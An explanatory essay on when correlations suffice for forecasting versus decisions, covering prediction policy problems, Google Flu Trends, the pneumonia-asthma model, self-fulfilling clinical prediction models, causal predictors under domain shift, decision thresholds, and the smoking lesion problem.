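Emulating a trial takes a lot of work, and some decisions don't require it. The New Atlantis' *Correlation, Causation, and Confusion* gives the example of a car model that has more accidents than others. The car may tip over easily, or it may appeal to reckless drivers, but an insurance company should charge more for it in either case. A government that wants fewer accidents has to know which explanation is right, because banning the car would achieve little if reckless drivers switched to another model.

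People use correlations to do three different things:

- forecast what will happen
- choose who should receive something that already has a known benefit
- choose what to change

A correlation can be good enough for prediction but misleading as a guide to decisions. The psychologist John Gottman watched couples talk and predicted, with up to 94 per cent accuracy, which would divorce within three years. Contempt and defensiveness were among the strongest signs. Some magazines then told readers they could protect their marriages by avoiding these behaviours. The New Atlantis points out that defensiveness may be a symptom of other problems, in which case suppressing it would do little to prevent a divorce.

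### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella with someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. Both want to know about rain, but only the second person needs to know what causes it. If X is the decision, Y is the amount of rain and π is the payoff, the effect of the decision on the payoff is

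dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

∂π/∂X is the direct effect of the decision X on the payoff π at a given level of rain Y. An umbrella is useful in the rain and a nuisance otherwise, so this effect depends on Y and the decision requires a forecast. ∂Y/∂X is the effect of the decision on the rain, which is zero for an umbrella. For a rain dance, it is the only thing that matters besides the cost of hiring the dancers.

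If getting soaked is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella, it is worth carrying one whenever the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. A barometer is a good guide to that chance, although it has no effect on the weather.

A forecast can be accurate without a correct estimate of how much each variable matters. Suppose an outcome rises by 4 for each unit of some variable, but a small study estimates this slope with a standard error of 10. For someone one unit above average, using the estimate adds 100 (10²) to the expected squared error of the forecast, while ignoring the variable adds only 16 (4²). Machine-learning methods automatically shrink or drop uncertain coefficients. This can improve forecasts, but it makes the coefficients unreliable as estimates of causal effects.

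### Choosing whom to treat

Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacements, which relieve pain but take months to recover from, so the operation is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. In a sample of 98,090 older Americans who had one of these operations in 2010, 4.2 per cent died between one and twelve months later. The researchers used 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims to predict which patients would die in that period, and tested the predictions on patients they had set aside.

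Among the 1 per cent with the highest predicted risk, 43.5 per cent died in that period. (The paper's text gives 56 per cent, but the lower figure fits better with its statement that this group accounts for a tenth of futile operations.) Replacing the riskiest 10 per cent with other eligible patients would avoid about 10,500 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. It would also delay surgery for about 38,500 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Applying the rule only to the riskiest 1 per cent would reduce that ratio to about 1.5.

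This decision still relies on the causal knowledge that the operation relieves pain, which surgeons already have from other sources. It also requires an assumption about how the benefit varies with risk. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk, someone with a 20 per cent risk gains 5 percentage points and someone with a 4 per cent risk gains 1, so doctors should start with the people at highest risk. That would be wrong if those people had damage that the drug could not affect. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the riskiest patients might have had more to gain from surgery, and found that earlier visits for joint pain and physiotherapy did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which is reassuring but indirect evidence.

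In *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, Gwern asks why anyone except a life insurance company would care about a correlation that isn't causal. The joint replacement example is a good answer. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) studied predictive algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and estimated that each would benefit the public at no net cost to the government. They recommend further development and careful evaluation rather than immediate expansion. That caution is sensible because introducing an algorithm is an intervention, and its effect depends on more than its accuracy.

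### When the process changes

Forecasting without causal knowledge is safe if the process that generated the data stays the same and acting on the forecast does not change that process. Carrying an umbrella when rain is forecast meets both conditions, but many other uses of prediction do not.

Google Flu Trends violated the first condition. It used searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms, about two weeks ahead of the official figures. Engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points and kept the best matches. With so many candidates, some terms were bound to match by chance or because they were popular in winter, such as searches about high school basketball, which the engineers had to remove. The system then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

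Google revised the system, but from August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates were more than double the official ones. Changes to the search engine probably contributed. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional search terms, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Searches about flu could therefore increase even when flu did not. Google's engineers were right that flu causes searches, but they did not allow for the other things that affect searches.

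The correlation was still useful. The system's average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from old official figures, but combining the two and regularly correcting for recent errors would have reduced it to 0.23. A forecaster who regularly checks predictions against actual outcomes can often adjust to a changing process without understanding why it changed.

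### Patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The most accurate was a neural network. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the team decided not to use it. A less accurate model, which produced readable rules, had learned from the same data that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

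Doctors thought the pattern was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to hospital, and often to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to bring their risk below the average. Sending them home would have removed the care that lowered their risk. In intervention notation, the model estimated P(death | asthma) under existing treatment, but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)).

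The neural network had presumably learned the same thing, and the team could not tell what else it had learned. A later model that people could read had similar patterns for patients with a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease. Researchers can correct such a model by hand, for example by making asthma raise the predicted risk, but the reason to do so came from the doctors, not the data. More data would not have helped much either. If nearly every patient with asthma received intensive care, the data would include almost no cases showing what happens without it.

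Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that an insurer should keep the asthma rule. Including the rule improves the insurer's forecast of how many customers will survive, provided the insurer does not influence how doctors treat them.

### Measures that people try to influence

People may also change their behaviour once they know someone is using a measure to make decisions. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments try to use them for control.

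Suppose half of a university's applicants are conscientious. Of these, 80 per cent do voluntary work, compared with 20 per cent of the others, so an applicant who volunteers has an 80 per cent chance of being conscientious. If the university starts to favour volunteers, and all the conscientious applicants and 90 per cent of the others now volunteer, that chance falls to 53 per cent, which makes volunteering almost useless as a sign of conscientiousness.

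The outcome would be better if volunteering made people conscientious, because the university would have more conscientious students, even though it would find applicants harder to tell apart. Knowing whether a measure is a cause or only a sign therefore helps to predict the effect of rewarding it.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

People usually notice when a model stops working, but a problem is harder to notice when acting on a prediction makes it come true. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while appearing at least as accurate as before.

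Their example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those who will live longest according to a model. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping.

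With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive after six months, fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Here the AUC rises because 20 more patients died, all of them in the group that the model predicted would do badly.

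A model can also become less accurate because doctors use it to help patients. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 40 per cent risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10 per cent risk, none of whom have had treatment. If doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, they prevent 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though it had helped prevent heart attacks.

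Another measure of accuracy is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent have the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal a change, because the model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 per cent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed the outcome for any group. Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, although they conclude that it cannot. If the hospital had instead stopped treating the slow-growing tumours, just as many patients would have survived and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided side effects from a treatment that did not help them.

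The proofs cover a simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone or nobody and the model divides patients into two groups. The radiotherapy example is hypothetical. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example, in which patients are denied ECMO based on a model's predictions because few similar patients have survived. Nobody then notices when better technology would have saved them. These examples show how the harm could arise, but not how often it does. Doctors do use predictions this way, though. Some scores for small-cell lung cancer are meant partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

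In a 2023 preprint of the same paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors or clinics get access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes. This tests the effect of using the model, which is what a hospital needs to know. It doesn't require anyone to understand how the model makes its predictions.

### Do causes predict better in new places?

A model can also fail when someone uses it in a different place. Many researchers have proposed that predictions based on the causes of an outcome should stay accurate across places better than predictions based on its effects or other correlates. For example, sun exposure may cause skin cancer in the same way in two countries, while a symptom of the disease looks different on darker skin. If the model includes every direct cause, and those causes still produce the outcome in the same way, changes in other variables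 cannot make it misleading.

But a model that ignores symptoms also gives up useful information. Let Y = X + u, where X is a cause of Y, and Z = Y + v, where Z is a symptom. The noise terms u and v are independent with a variance of 1. Predicting Y from X alone gives a mean squared error of 1 everywhere. Using the symptom as well, the best prediction is X + ½(Z − X), and its error is only ½. If the symptom is higher by s in a new place, the error rises to

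½ + s²/4

This exceeds 1 only when s is greater than about 1.4, so ignoring the symptom is better only when it shifts by more than about 1.4 standard deviations of its noise.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the proposal on 16 real prediction tasks, such as diagnosing diabetes in different ethnic groups. In every task, models that used all the available variables were more accurate in the new setting than models that used only causes. They also lost no more accuracy than the causes-only models when moved to the new setting. Adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, improved predictions.

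Nastl and Hardt were strict about what counted as a cause. For deaths in hospital they accepted only 5 of 7,491 variables, so it isn't surprising that the causal models were less accurate. But models using a looser list of 1,445 variables still did no better than models using all 7,491. The researchers stress that the results do not refute the theory, which assumes that the data include all the direct causes. The results suggest instead that real datasets rarely meet its assumptions.

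Other tests suggest that causal methods help mainly when the change is large. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that methods designed for new settings beat ordinary training significantly only when a misleading correlation was extreme, and even then performed poorly. *CAFE* (2026) reports that a method guided by approximate causal structure lost three to four times less accuracy than the strongest alternatives, but the shifts tested were designed to leave causal relations unchanged. The method also kept its accuracy fairly well on census data from different states and years. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the standard tests favor different methods and that some tests are not valid, which makes methods hard to compare.

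Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) help to explain these results in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They consider an analyst who has plenty of old data, a few cases from the new setting, and several candidate models based on partial causal knowledge. If the best candidate's mean squared error is lower than the others' by Δ, the analyst needs roughly 1/Δ new cases to identify it, and no method can reliably identify it with far fewer. A large shift makes Δ large, so a few cases are enough. In favourable conditions, a model with 20 variables might then need on the order of 20 new cases instead of 2,000 to get within 0.01 of the lowest possible error. When the shift is small, the candidates perform almost equally well, and causal knowledge does little to improve predictions.

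For forecasting, it usually makes sense to use every variable that improves the prediction and to check the model on data from the new setting. Causal knowledge helps forecasting most when that setting is very different and has little data. Choosing what to change, however, is a causal question from the start.

### Acting when the link may not be causal

People often have to choose what to change without knowing whether a correlation is causal. Let p be the probability that it is, B the benefit of acting if so, and C the cost of acting, which they pay either way. Doing nothing is worth zero and acting is worth pB − C on average, so they should act if

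pB > C, or p > C/B

If acting has a cost of 5 and brings a benefit of 100 only when the claim is true, acting is worthwhile on average when the claim has more than a 5 per cent chance of being true, so someone can be right to act on a claim that is probably false.

A low threshold doesn't justify acting on every correlation, though. B is the benefit of acting, not the size of the correlation, so if half of the correlation is due to confounding, B falls to 50 and the threshold doubles. p may also be very low for a correlation found by searching a large database. Gwern cites a 1987 comparison by Fraker and Maynard, in which none of 12 observational estimates for one employment programme, and 4 of 12 for another, came reasonably close to the randomised result. These figures don't give us p directly, since an effect can exist even if its estimated size is wrong, but they are a reason not to assume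 that p is high.

Acting can also do harm. If it has a probability q of causing a harm H, the rule becomes

p > (C + qH)/B

A 3 per cent chance of a harm of 100 raises the threshold from 5 to 8 per cent. Doctors had a plausible reason to expect a benefit from the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, but they gave too little weight to the chance of harm.

A trial can be worth more than acting at once. With p = 20 per cent, B = 100 and C = 5, acting now is worth 15. A trial that costs 2 and gives a certain answer is worth more, because people then pay for the action only if it works:

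0.2 × (100 − 5) − 2 = 17

If waiting for the result loses a tenth of the benefit, the value of running the trial first falls to 15, the same as acting now. If acting now also carries an 8 per cent chance of a harm of 100, and the trial would reveal this in time, acting now is worth 7 and the trial is clearly better. A trial is most valuable when p is near the threshold, where the decision could easily go either way. At p = 99 per cent, it could save at most 0.05, before counting the loss to people who go without treatment.

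Gwern argues that we should ask whether it could be ethical not to run a randomised experiment. That is a good default for expensive or risky policies with uncertain effects, but a bad rule when the evidence is already strong, as it arguably was for ECMO in newborn babies.

The threshold is lower for actions that people can reverse. Suppose the benefit and the cost are spread evenly over ten years, and a year is enough to find out whether the policy works. A government that stops after a failed first year loses only 0.5, so it should try the policy if

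p × 95 > (1 − p) × 0.5

which is true for any p above about 0.5 per cent. But being able to stop is useful only if someone can tell that the policy has failed. Doctors could have stopped prescribing encainide on any day, but they learned of the extra deaths only because a trial had a placebo group. Governments that introduce a policy gradually can often choose by lottery which places get it first, and so act and run a trial at the same time.

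### The smoking lesion

Philosophers disagree about whether a correlation can be a reason to act when we know it isn't causal. In a standard example, we suppose that Fisher was right about smoking. Some people are born with a lesion that makes them want to smoke and also gives them cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. If you enjoy smoking and don't know whether you have the lesion, should you smoke?

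Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected consequences, using P(outcome | do(act)). Smoking cannot give you the lesion, so the theory recommends smoking if you enjoy it. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about what will happen, using P(outcome | act). Smokers are more likely to have the lesion, so smoking would be bad news, and the theory seems to recommend abstaining. Most people find this absurd because abstaining would not make anybody healthier, and many philosophers have treated the case as a refutation of evidential decision theory.

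Defenders give the "tickle" reply, whose best-known version comes from the philosopher Ellery Eells. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, you can notice whether you have the urge (the tickle) before you decide whether to smoke. Suppose 200 people out of 1,000 have the lesion. The urge affects 80 per cent of people with the lesion and 20 per cent of those without it. Smoking rates are 90 per cent among people with the urge and 10 per cent among people without the urge, whether or not they have the lesion.

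| Share with the lesion | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People with the urge | 144 of 288 (50%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| People without the urge | 4 of 68 (6%) | 36 of 612 (6%) |
| Everyone | 148 of 356 (42%) | 52 of 644 (8%) |

Suppose that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, and that smoking has a value of 1 and cancer a value of −100. Using the figures for the whole population, evidential decision theory values smoking at about −41 and abstaining at about −8. But someone who feels the urge to smoke should use the figures for people with that urge. Smoking is then worth −49 and abstaining −50, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend smoking.

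This is back-door adjustment. The correlation runs along the path smoking ← urge ← lesion → cancer, and holding the urge fixed blocks that path. The reply therefore has the same weakness as any other adjustment, and fails if the lesion also affects the choice in a way the person can't detect. Eells thought that a rational person who knew their own beliefs and desires would not be in this position. The philosopher David Lewis objected that a theory of decision should also guide people who don't know themselves that well. Lewis seems right that the reply does not make the two theories equivalent. But it does make this example a much weaker objection to evidential decision theory, which doesn't require people to ignore what they know about themselves.

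The puzzle also stipulates that smoking is harmless, but no smoker in the 1950s could have known that. Suppose smoking is again worth 1, cancer is worth −100, and smoking, if it causes cancer, raises the risk by 10 percentage points. The expected harm from smoking is then 10 times the probability that it causes cancer, so even a causal decision theorist should have given up smoking unless they were more than 90 per cent sure that Fisher was right.
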